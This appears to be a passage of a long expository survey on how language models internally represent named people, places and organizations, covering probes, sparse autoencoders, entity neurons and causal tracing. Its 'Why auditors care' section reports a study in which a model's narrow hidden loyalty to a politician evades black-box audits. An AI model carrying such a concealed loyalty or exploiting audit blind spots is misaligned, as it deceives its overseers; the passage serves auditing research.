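# How language models represent named people, organizations and states

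## Background: names, layers and the tools for looking inside

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It reads the text in small pieces, turns each piece into a long list of numbers, and passes those lists through a few dozen layers of arithmetic to make its prediction. When the text contains a name, such as "Barack Obama", "the FBI" or "Japan", the numbers come to carry information about who or what the name stands for. A model that reads "Barack Obama was born in" will usually continue with Hawaii or Honolulu. Those five words don't contain the answer, so it has to come from inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behavior by its internal computations, studies what form the information takes there.

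An entity is the particular person, organization, state or place that a name refers to. A surface form is one written name for an entity, so "NYT" and "The New York Times" are two surface forms of the same entity. A language model receives only surface forms, not a list of entities. Anything inside the network that serves as such a list develops during training, as a by-product of predicting text.

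### One name on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same kind. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies two of them, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28.

Before the first layer, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The splits have little to do with meaning. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out that the tokenizer of Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and that it splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. The name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, an example from Geva and colleagues, becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". A common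 name like "Barack Obama" often needs only two tokens, "Barack" and "Obama".

The model looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector is the token's static embedding, and it is the same for "Obama" in a presidential biography as for Obama, a city on the coast of Japan. Everything that tells the two apart has to come from the layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron", a small feed-forward network), and each part adds a vector to what is already there:

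$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention adds in that layer, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP adds. The running sum at each token is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is called an activation. Later layers can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

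Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes it in terms of the query, key and value vectors that the model computes for each token. To update the vector at "Obama", the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including "Obama", turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions. If "Barack" gets a high weight, its value contributes heavily to the updated vector at "Obama", which then differs from the vector at the same token in "Michelle Obama". Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

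The MLP part works on each token separately and consists of thousands of neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a pair of vectors. The first detects a pattern in the residual stream, and the better the match, the larger the number the neuron produces. The neuron multiplies the second vector by this number and adds the result to the stream. So a neuron might detect the combination of "Obama" with traces of "Barack" and write something that later layers can use to retrieve facts about the man. The paper reports a neuron in layer 2 of the model Qwen2.5-7B that behaves much like this.

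After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token of the prompt into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In "Barack Obama was born in", the final token is "in", so attention has to carry information about Obama from the name to "in" before the model can answer.

Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, researchers who study names usually read the activation at the name's last token, the only one in the name that can draw on all the others. At "Barack", the model has no access to what follows. Feucht and colleagues give the example of the Space Needle in Seattle. At "Space", the text could still turn out to be about *Space Jam* or a space station, so the model cannot yet add anything about Seattle. Geva and colleagues found far more vocabulary related to the subject in the vector at its last token than at its first. However, Feucht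 and colleagues note that a model may identify some names earlier, such as the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff", with two tokens still to come.

### Three things the vector could hold

A middle-layer activation at the name "Obama" could hold the entity's identity, meaning whatever distinguishes this man from every other person, including others with the same surname. It could also hold attributes, such as that he was born in Honolulu, is a lawyer and a Democrat, and was the 44th president. Finally, it could hold an evaluation, meaning some trace of approval or disapproval.

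A model might distinguish an obscure mayor from all other people yet hold almost no facts about her. It might represent a senator's party without any bias for or against him. Facts and opinions are easiest to confuse in politics, because a measurement that sorts politicians into left and right may be detecting their party membership, which is a fact, and a careless reader will take it for the model's opinion of them.

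### Probes and directions

The simplest way to find out what information an activation holds is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the activation alone. For one of the 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a language model on athletes' names and saved the activation at the last token of each. They labeled the activation 1 for a basketball player such as Jimmy Butler and 0 for someone like the baseball player Steve Balboni, then trained a probe to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe correctly classifies names that weren't in its training set, the activations contain information about the athlete's sport.

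Most probes are linear. They compute a score $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the activation and $w$ is a vector of weights that defines a direction in activation space. In a probe for "basketball player", moving an activation along that direction raises the score. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which only some are. The strong version is false, since some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and finding a direction for one property in one model is little evidence about other properties or other models.

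A failed probe can also mislead, because the model may represent the information in terms the researchers did not think to try first. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified the piece on each square as black or white reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but probes that classified it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent.

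### Ablation, patching and steering

Unlike a probe, which doesn't alter the model's computation, an intervention changes an activation during a run so that the researcher can see the effect on the output. There are three common kinds of intervention.

- Ablation removes something. Geva and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is Apple) and blocked attention from the prompt's last token to the tokens of the subject. When they did so in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 percent.
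- Patching swaps something in from another run. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of taking an activation from "the capital of Italy is" and inserting it into "the capital of France is", to see whether the answer shifts from Paris to Rome.
- Steering pushes an activation along a direction. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge inside their model Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's text drifted toward the bridge.

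Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both answers in the example are capital cities, so patching will miss the components that make the answer a city rather than a person or a date.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Probes find only what a researcher already has labels for. A tool that could list everything in an activation would be better, but neurons are hard to use as that list because many seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

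A space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a mid-sized model, can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. But two directions picked at random are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. If a network can work with that much interference, it can use far more directions than it has dimensions. This works as long as few concepts are active at once, a condition named entities usually meet because almost every sentence mentions very few of them.

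The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a separate network, and researchers train it to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2\right], \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

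where $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is active (zero or more), $b$ is a constant vector and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second punishes the use of many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Each entry, with its strength, is a feature. The Golden Gate Bridge direction was one of these. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any token.

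These dictionaries only approximate the model. That team's dictionaries left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained. Sharkey and colleagues cite a harsher test in which GPT-4, run on activations rebuilt from a 16-million-entry dictionary, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on SAE features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes.

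Several researchers have recently returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using MLP neurons as using SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write rather than what activates them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, though the figure depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations.

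None of this rules out superposition in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The question matters for names because there are so many of them. English Wikipedia alone has more than a million biographies, and Qwen2.5-7B has about half a million MLP neurons, so a model of that size cannot have a separate neuron for every person.

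### Decodable or used

A probe that predicts "Democrat" from the activation at "Obama" shows that the information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues advise researchers to use probes only to generate hypotheses, and to confirm those hypotheses with interventions.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows that probes can recover information a model does not use. The transformers processed strings of nested brackets, and probes could recover the nesting depth, the distance between two brackets in the nested structure, and which open bracket was next to close. Erasing the depth and distance directions barely affected performance, but cutting attention to the bracket next in line to close severely damaged it.

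Activations can also affect a model's answer even when probes can barely read that answer from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image models that count objects, where patching certain middle-layer activations changed the models' answers.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. In one of its examples, suddenly silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover, because the sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream. Transformers have a similar problem. When researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss. So if switching off a neuron wipes out a model's recall of facts about Obama, the neuron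 may encode who he is, relay a signal from elsewhere, or merely disrupt later layers when it is switched off. Distinguishing these explanations takes further experiments that test what else should change under each one.

### Why auditors care, and the views on offer

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could detect a model's hidden loyalty to one politician from its replies alone. The auditors almost never did unless they already knew the politician's name, and even then they usually failed. An auditor who looks inside a model will find distinctive activity for every famous politician, company and government, because the model cannot tell them apart without it. To spot a suspicious case, the auditor must know what ordinary ones look like or have a copy of the model from before the suspected change. Shone and Dunlap (2026)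 had such a copy in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they compared each neuron of a finetuned model with its counterpart in the base model.

Researchers have proposed five main accounts of what an ordinary entity representation is:

- An entity has a neuron or SAE feature of its own, which responds to it across many contexts.
- A model assembles the entity over many layers, adding information to the name's last token as it goes.
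- Attributes such as a city's latitude or a politician's party lie along directions that all entities of a kind share.
- Much of what probes decode as attributes is word association, a residue of which words turn up together in the training text.
- Within a given text, a model tags each entity with a temporary label and uses it to keep track of who has which property.

The accounts overlap, and many researchers hold more than one. A single neuron can start a process that later layers complete, and a direction for latitude can come from word associations. Yona and colleagues, whose Obama neuron is one of the best examples found of the first account, say that such neurons are only part of the explanation.

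## The view that an entity has its own neuron or feature

On this view, a model has a single unit for Barack Obama, either an MLP neuron or an SAE feature, that is active when the text is about him and inactive otherwise. If famous entities had such units, an auditor could look up the one for a particular politician, see which texts activate it, and switch it off to see what changes.

### Grandmother cells and person neurons

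Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether the brain has neurons dedicated to a single entity. They call these grandmother cells, after a story that Jerome Lettvin told his students around 1969, in which a surgeon removes every brain cell that responds to a patient's mother and then moves on to grandmothers. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from single neurons in epilepsy patients and found one that responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all to other faces. In 2008, however, they argued that such neurons were not grandmother cells. A recording session samples a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons and uses perhaps a hundred pictures, so if only one neuron responded to Aniston, the researchers would almost certainly have missed it. There are probably a great many such neurons, and each probably responds to other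 things that the patients were not shown.

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, so they don't have to rely on a sample. In 2021 Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described person neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. One responded to pictures of Donald Trump and to his written name, and more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence. Cammarata has since described a neuron in a language model that responds to Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him.

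### Features for people, countries and a bridge

Templeton and colleagues found SAE features for individual people and countries in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The people included Albert Einstein, Margaret Thatcher, Richard Feynman, Amelia Earhart and Rosalind Franklin, and the countries included Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland. Many of the country features were active on descriptions of the country as well as on its name.

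The team studied the Golden Gate Bridge feature most closely. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about a thousand passages fitted the feature's label, and almost all those with strong activations did. Some passages with weaker activations were about other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, though the team had trained the dictionary only on text. They had more trouble determining whether the feature responds every time the bridge comes up, which a unit that stands for an entity would also have to do.

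At the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features were one for the landmark itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" as part of a proper name, and one for famous landmarks in general. If someone removed only the first, the other four would still narrow the subject to a famous bridge called Golden Gate.

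To test the feature's effect on behavior, Templeton and colleagues clamped it, holding it at a fixed strength whatever the text. At ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put this version online for 24 hours. According to *Golden Gate Claude*, the model advised a user with ten dollars to spend to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and answered a request for a love story with one about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

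The demonstration set the feature to ten times its natural maximum, which shows what a direction can do to the output but much less about how the model uses it when reading ordinary text. Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of ordinary use. The prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", and the model correctly preferred Sacramento to Albany. Templeton and colleagues set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how far the preference shrank. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

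So the model used one Bryant feature for two different questions, while the facts about him had their own features. The team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method found mostly features for the input words or the output. The Bryant example also showed that strong activation is a poor guide to importance, since the important Lakers and California features were only the 70th and 97th most active on the prompt.

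### Doubts about sparse autoencoder features

Other models besides GPT-4 also predict text much worse when they run on activations rebuilt by an SAE. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best SAEs of the time usually did about as much damage or more. He added that studying how features interact means inserting SAEs at several layers at once, which could increase the damage. In the same discussion, Leo Gao, who trained large SAEs at OpenAI, largely agreed but argued that reconstruction is only half of what matters, and the other half is whether people can explain when each feature is active. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, guessed that SAEs could be useful tools anyway.

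SAE features also have trouble beating simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that they gave probes no consistent advantage was one of several such results. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, SAE features were worse than prompting at steering models, and worse at detecting concepts than a direction computed by subtracting one average activation from another. Supporters can reply that the simpler methods all need someone to name the concept first, while an SAE may find a feature that nobody was looking for. That is a fair defense of SAEs as a search tool, but it does not support the claim that the features are the model's own units.

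*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) raises a more basic worry. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. SAEs can similarly produce plausible-looking features from an untrained network with random weights. One possible reason is that text already has the kind of sparse structure that an SAE looks for, and a random network largely preserves it. An SAE on a random network might then find a "Japan" feature simply because the word "Japan" is in the input.

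Some features in trained models clearly reflect things the model has learned, and a network with random weights could not have moved from Kobe Bryant to Sacramento. But a tidy list of matching passages is, by itself, weak evidence that a feature reflects something learned. Researchers still use SAEs, and a contribution to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that introduces a new variety of SAE calls them a valuable tool.

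### Neurons come back

A neuron is part of the model, so studying it requires no dictionary and introduces no reconstruction error. The usual objection is that neurons are hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found the features significantly easier to interpret. They also looked for neurons that matched the features, and for 82 percent of the features they examined, no neuron in any earlier layer had activations that correlated above 0.3 with the feature's.

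Some of the 2026 work disputes the premise. Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect on a model's answer, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and fixed all the others at their average activation. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce the model's preferences almost perfectly. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output vector, which mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Measuring the neurons before that mixing made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

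The same paper has one experiment relevant to entities, in which a user asks Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The tracing method found 257 neurons with a sizable effect on the answer, and the team sorted 23 that had informative descriptions into six groups. When they suppressed the two neurons in the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. The "Dallas" group also has two neurons, but according to their automatic descriptions, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. If those descriptions are right, neither is a Dallas neuron, and the model has to identify the city from several neurons together.

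Cammarata explains such mixtures by proposing that a neuron starts with one meaning and then extends to related ones. In Cammarata's example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata also found that a small image model has one neuron for cars in general where a larger one has neurons for particular kinds of car. If the same holds for names, a small language model would have neurons for groups of entities, and a larger one would have more neurons for individuals. Nobody in this debate has tested that prediction on people or countries.

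The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured how much of its network a model needs at any moment. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its MLP units, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had either one role or one role that was far more important than the others. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has to do with tornadoes.

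The post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if a large model has a neuron for Obama, its prediction at a token about him also depends on a great many other neurons.

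Shone and Dunlap found the same spread for facts in Part 1 of their study. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Their paper also shows that a neuron that represents a name can easily be mistaken for one that represents a person. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

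These studies make it more plausible that a neuron could stand for an entity, since they suggest that most neurons have a describable function. Apart from the Dallas question, they barely address whether particular people, states or organizations have their own neurons. The main evidence on that comes from the study of entity cells.

### Finding an entity cell

Yona and colleagues define an entity cell as a neuron that responds selectively to one entity and writes information about it into the residual stream. They studied 200 popular entities, mostly people, places and films, in seven models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They put each entity in short prompts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name.

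Some neurons are always busy, so the team first put each activation on a common scale. They measured the neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over 399 general prompts and computed

$$z(x) = \frac{a(x) - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on prompt $x$ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Then they gave each neuron a stability score for the entity:

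$$S = \frac{\left(\text{mean of } z \text{ over the entity's prompts}\right)^2}{\left(\text{standard deviation of } z \text{ over the same prompts}\right) + \epsilon}$$

A neuron scores high if it responds strongly to the name, and by about the same amount whatever else the prompt mentions. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate cell.

Suppose that on two prompts about Obama, neuron A has $z$ values of 20 and 22. The mean is 21 and the standard deviation is 1, so the score is 441. Neuron B has values of 35 and 5. Its mean is nearly as high, at 20, but its standard deviation is 15, so its score is only about 27. The score rightly ranks A above B, since B may be responding to something in the first prompt other than Obama. But neuron C, with values of 3.00 and 3.01, barely responds to Obama and still scores about 1,800, four times as high as A, because its standard deviation is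 only 0.005.

The team used only two prompts per entity, which they acknowledge can make the result for a single entity unstable. With about half a million neurons to search, some will respond almost identically to two prompts by chance. The search also always returns a top-ranked neuron, even if the entity has no neuron of its own. The dead salmon study had the same problem. Evidence that an entity has its own neuron therefore has to come from the later tests.

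In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, the top neuron lay in layers 0 to 5 (of 28) for 99 percent of the entities. The two exceptions were *Power* and *Saw*, titles that are also ordinary words. The score probably encourages this early clustering, which the architecture does not require, as Yona and colleagues point out. The word before the name changes from prompt to prompt, and by the later layers more attention steps have mixed that word into the activation at the name, so neurons there will tend to vary more.

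### Switching cells off and on

The first test was a form of ablation in which Yona and colleagues multiplied the candidate neuron's activation by a number that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3, rather than setting the activation to zero. They scored the model's recall of facts on a scale where 1 is normal, using its answers about unfamiliar names as the baseline. At −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidate neurons, 131 passed this kind of test, which required a substantial loss for the matching entity without a general breakdown of the model.

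Multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 reverses its usual output and triples its strength. The result shows that the neuron's output direction matters a great deal for how the model handles Obama. It is weaker evidence that the model needs the neuron, because pushing the residual stream hard in the opposite direction may do more damage than removing the neuron's contribution.

The second test went in the other direction. The team took questions about the 131 remaining entities, such as who Obama's spouse is, and replaced the name with the letter X. At the X they inserted an average vector computed over many entities, which carries no particular identity. They then set the one neuron to

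$$m + \alpha\,(v - m)$$

where $m$ is the neuron's value in the average vector, $v$ is its usual value when the entity's name is present, and $\alpha$ is the injection strength. With $\alpha = 1$ the neuron has exactly its normal value for Obama. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

Given the actual names, the model answered 109 of 262 questions correctly by this standard. When an X replaced the name in those 109 questions, injecting the matching entity's neuron recovered 63.3 percent of the answers. Injecting the average vector alone recovered 1.8 percent, as did injecting another entity's neuron. Nearly all of the effect came from one neuron per entity, since 41 of 79 entities passed with a single neuron and 42 with several.

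This is the best evidence for compact units. Changing a single number at a meaningless letter was often enough for the model to answer a question about a particular person or place. A network with random weights could not produce this result, because it has no facts to recover.

The 63 percent figure needs some discounting, because the team tried nine strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200, and reported the best, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. This can't explain the whole gap, though. If each of the nine tries had an independent 1.8 percent chance of success, only about 15 percent of entities would succeed at least once. A more serious concern is that the test looks only at the first token of the answer. Amplifying a neuron many times over may simply make words associated with Obama, such as "Michelle", more likely. The team also raises this possibility, which they call lexical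 priming.

### Where the evidence runs thin

The stability score compares an entity's prompts with general text, not with prompts about other entities, so the same neuron can score highest for more than one name. Three pairs in the full list share a neuron: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Troy and Helen of Troy, and the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the activation comes from the end of the name, so these neurons may be detecting the word. However, Mexico and New Mexico have separate neurons. Madrid and its football club both passed the ablation test with the same neuron, so passing doesn't prove that a neuron belongs to only one entity. The evidence that a neuron represents the entity rather than a word is stronger for some other names, because several spellings lead to the same neuron.

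The results also depend heavily on the model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the ablation test. The candidates in the newer Qwen3-8B were again in early layers, but only 42 entities passed the combined tests. The numbers are much lower outside the Qwen family. In the injection column below, an entity passes if injecting up to five cells restores at least 30 percent of the answer's normal probability and clearly beats the controls.

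| Model | Entities passing ablation, of 200 | Of those, passing injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Of the other models, OLMo-7B supports this view best, because most of its cells that passed ablation also passed injection. But ablation in OLMo also harmed recall of the control entity. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of cells that passed ablation, and in each model only five of them could bring back facts. The Llama result fits what Arora and colleagues saw in Llama, where the path from Dallas to Austin ran through neurons for other Texas places. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, Dallas has a cell that passed ablation, so different models may well store the same city in different ways.

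All 200 entities are famous, and the sample is least informative about the kinds that matter most to an auditor. It contains only six organizations: three rock bands, Atlético de Madrid, the European Union and the White House. It includes no companies, political parties or newspapers. Four of the six organizations passed the ablation test, including the European Union and the White House, but six is far too few to generalize about organizations.

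Even among heads of state and countries in the best model, Qwen2.5-7B, the results follow no obvious pattern. Lincoln, Jefferson, Obama and Trump have cells that passed, but Washington, Madison and George W. Bush do not. India, Japan, Brazil and Canada also have cells that passed, but China, Italy and Mexico do not. The model comes from a Chinese company and certainly holds plenty of information about China, so the missing cell can't mean that it has no representation of the country. Either the search picked the wrong neuron, or the model represents China in some less compact way.

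## The view that an entity is assembled layer by layer

The assembly view can easily explain the missing China cell in Qwen2.5-7B. The model may represent China through a process rather than a single unit, transforming the activation at the last token of the name until it distinguishes China from other countries and carries facts about it. Early layers merge the tokens of the name, MLP layers add related information, and attention heads later extract whichever fact is relevant to the text.

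### Merging the fragments of a name

The last token of a name often means little by itself, such as the "nea" in Pietro Mennea, yet later layers have to form a representation of the person from it. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied how this works for ordinary words. They took words that have their own token, such as "cats", split them into pieces like "ca" and "ts", and ran them through Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. At each layer, they found the token in the vocabulary whose static embedding was closest to the activation at the last piece. At layer 15, that token was the original word more than 80 percent of the time.

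For words with no token of their own, the team used a different test based on Patchscopes, a technique that uses the model itself to put an activation into words. They took the activation at the word's last token, inserted it into a prompt for repeating a word twice, and checked whether the model wrote out the whole word. Activations from early layers worked for up to 64 percent of the words, but for 23 percent no layer's activation worked.

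Attention seems to act first. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a word attends strongly to the pieces before it, and in later layers it largely ignores them. The MLPs act next. Kaplan and colleagues showed the MLPs' role by splitting country names in two and putting them into the prompt "The capital of [country] is". The model got 88 percent of the capitals right. Removing the few MLP updates that matched the country's name lowered accuracy to 41 percent, while removing the same number of updates at random lowered it to 74 percent.

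Feucht and colleagues found a sign of the same process in names. They trained linear probes on two Llama models to recover, from the activation at one token, that token and the ones just before it. At the last token of a name, the probes failed after a few layers, even for that token itself. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes could no longer recover "Star" or "Wars" from the activation at "Wars". The team suspects that the model overwrites the tokens with a representation of the film series. However, when they used this effect to list a model's hidden vocabulary, they recovered fewer than 2 percent of the multi-token words in their Wikipedia sample, so the effect is too weak to serve as a detector.

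*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the merging. It studies pairs of split words that share a piece. Llama-2-7B puts "po" and "or" together well, but mostly fails to put "err" and "or" together. The last piece is the same in both words, so the difference must reach it through attention. Copying the attention output at "or" in the model's second layer from a successful word into a failed one moved the final activation 53 percent of the way toward the successful word. For pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo-lder" and "fo-od", copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the MLP output also closed 53 percent of the gap. Attention evidently delivers a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there.

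All twelve models tested showed this division of labor. Models that use rotary position encoding, as most current open models do, did most of the merging in one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, took five to ten layers.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as retrieving the word from an inner lexicon, while Busigin and Pinter think it composes the word smoothly. Busigin and Pinter's evidence is that scaling the MLP's output up or down changed the result gradually, with no threshold. I doubt this settles the matter, since anything the MLP had retrieved would also fade gradually as its output was scaled down. They also acknowledge that their method cannot test proper names that always span several tokens, because it needs an intact single-token version for comparison. The disagreement matters more for names than for words, because a fact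 such as Obama's birth in Honolulu cannot be composed from "Barack" and "Obama".

### Tracing where the facts come in

An experiment in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) made the assembly view prominent. Its method, causal tracing, involves running a model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save every activation.
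2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one activation from the clean run, at one token and one layer.

If $P_*[o]$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ in the corrupted run, the importance of the activation $h$ at token $i$ and layer $\ell$ is

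$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean } h_i^{(\ell)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, by 18.6 percentage points. As expected, the team found important activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. They also found some much earlier, in the middle layers at the last token of the entity's name. Restoring the activation there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. MLP outputs accounted for most of the effect at that token, and attention for little.

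Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers receive an encoding of the entity and output facts about it, which accumulate at the last token of the name until attention copies them to the end of the prompt.

### Enrichment and extraction

Geva and colleagues converted the activation at the last token of the name into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, as the model does with its final layer. They then counted how many of the top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, leaving out common words. The share rose steadily through the layers to nearly 50 percent, compared with 4 percent for the average of the name's static embeddings in GPT-2. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for Iron Man included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark".

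When the team switched off the MLPs at that token for ten consecutive early layers, the share fell by about 88 percent. Switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30 percent. So this enrichment, as they call it, comes mainly from MLPs and begins in earlier layers than those identified by causal tracing.

The measure counts words related to the subject, even if they don't reflect facts about it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Researchers disagree about whether much of what looks like knowledge is association of this kind.

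Attention heads mostly do the extraction of a single fact from the enriched activation. The model first passes the relation, such as "is owned by", to the end of the prompt, where attention heads then read from the entity's last token. In GPT-2, the update from at least one attention layer had the model's eventual answer as its top token for 68 percent of questions, compared with 31 percent for the MLPs. Just before a head extracted the right answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the entity's token, so the heads don't simply copy the most prominent item there.

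The heads may also store facts. In 30 percent of these cases in GPT-2, the weights of some head mapped one of the name's tokens to the answer. So some of what a model stores about an entity may never appear in the activation at the entity's name, and an auditor who reads only that activation would miss it.

### Editing a fact, and an objection

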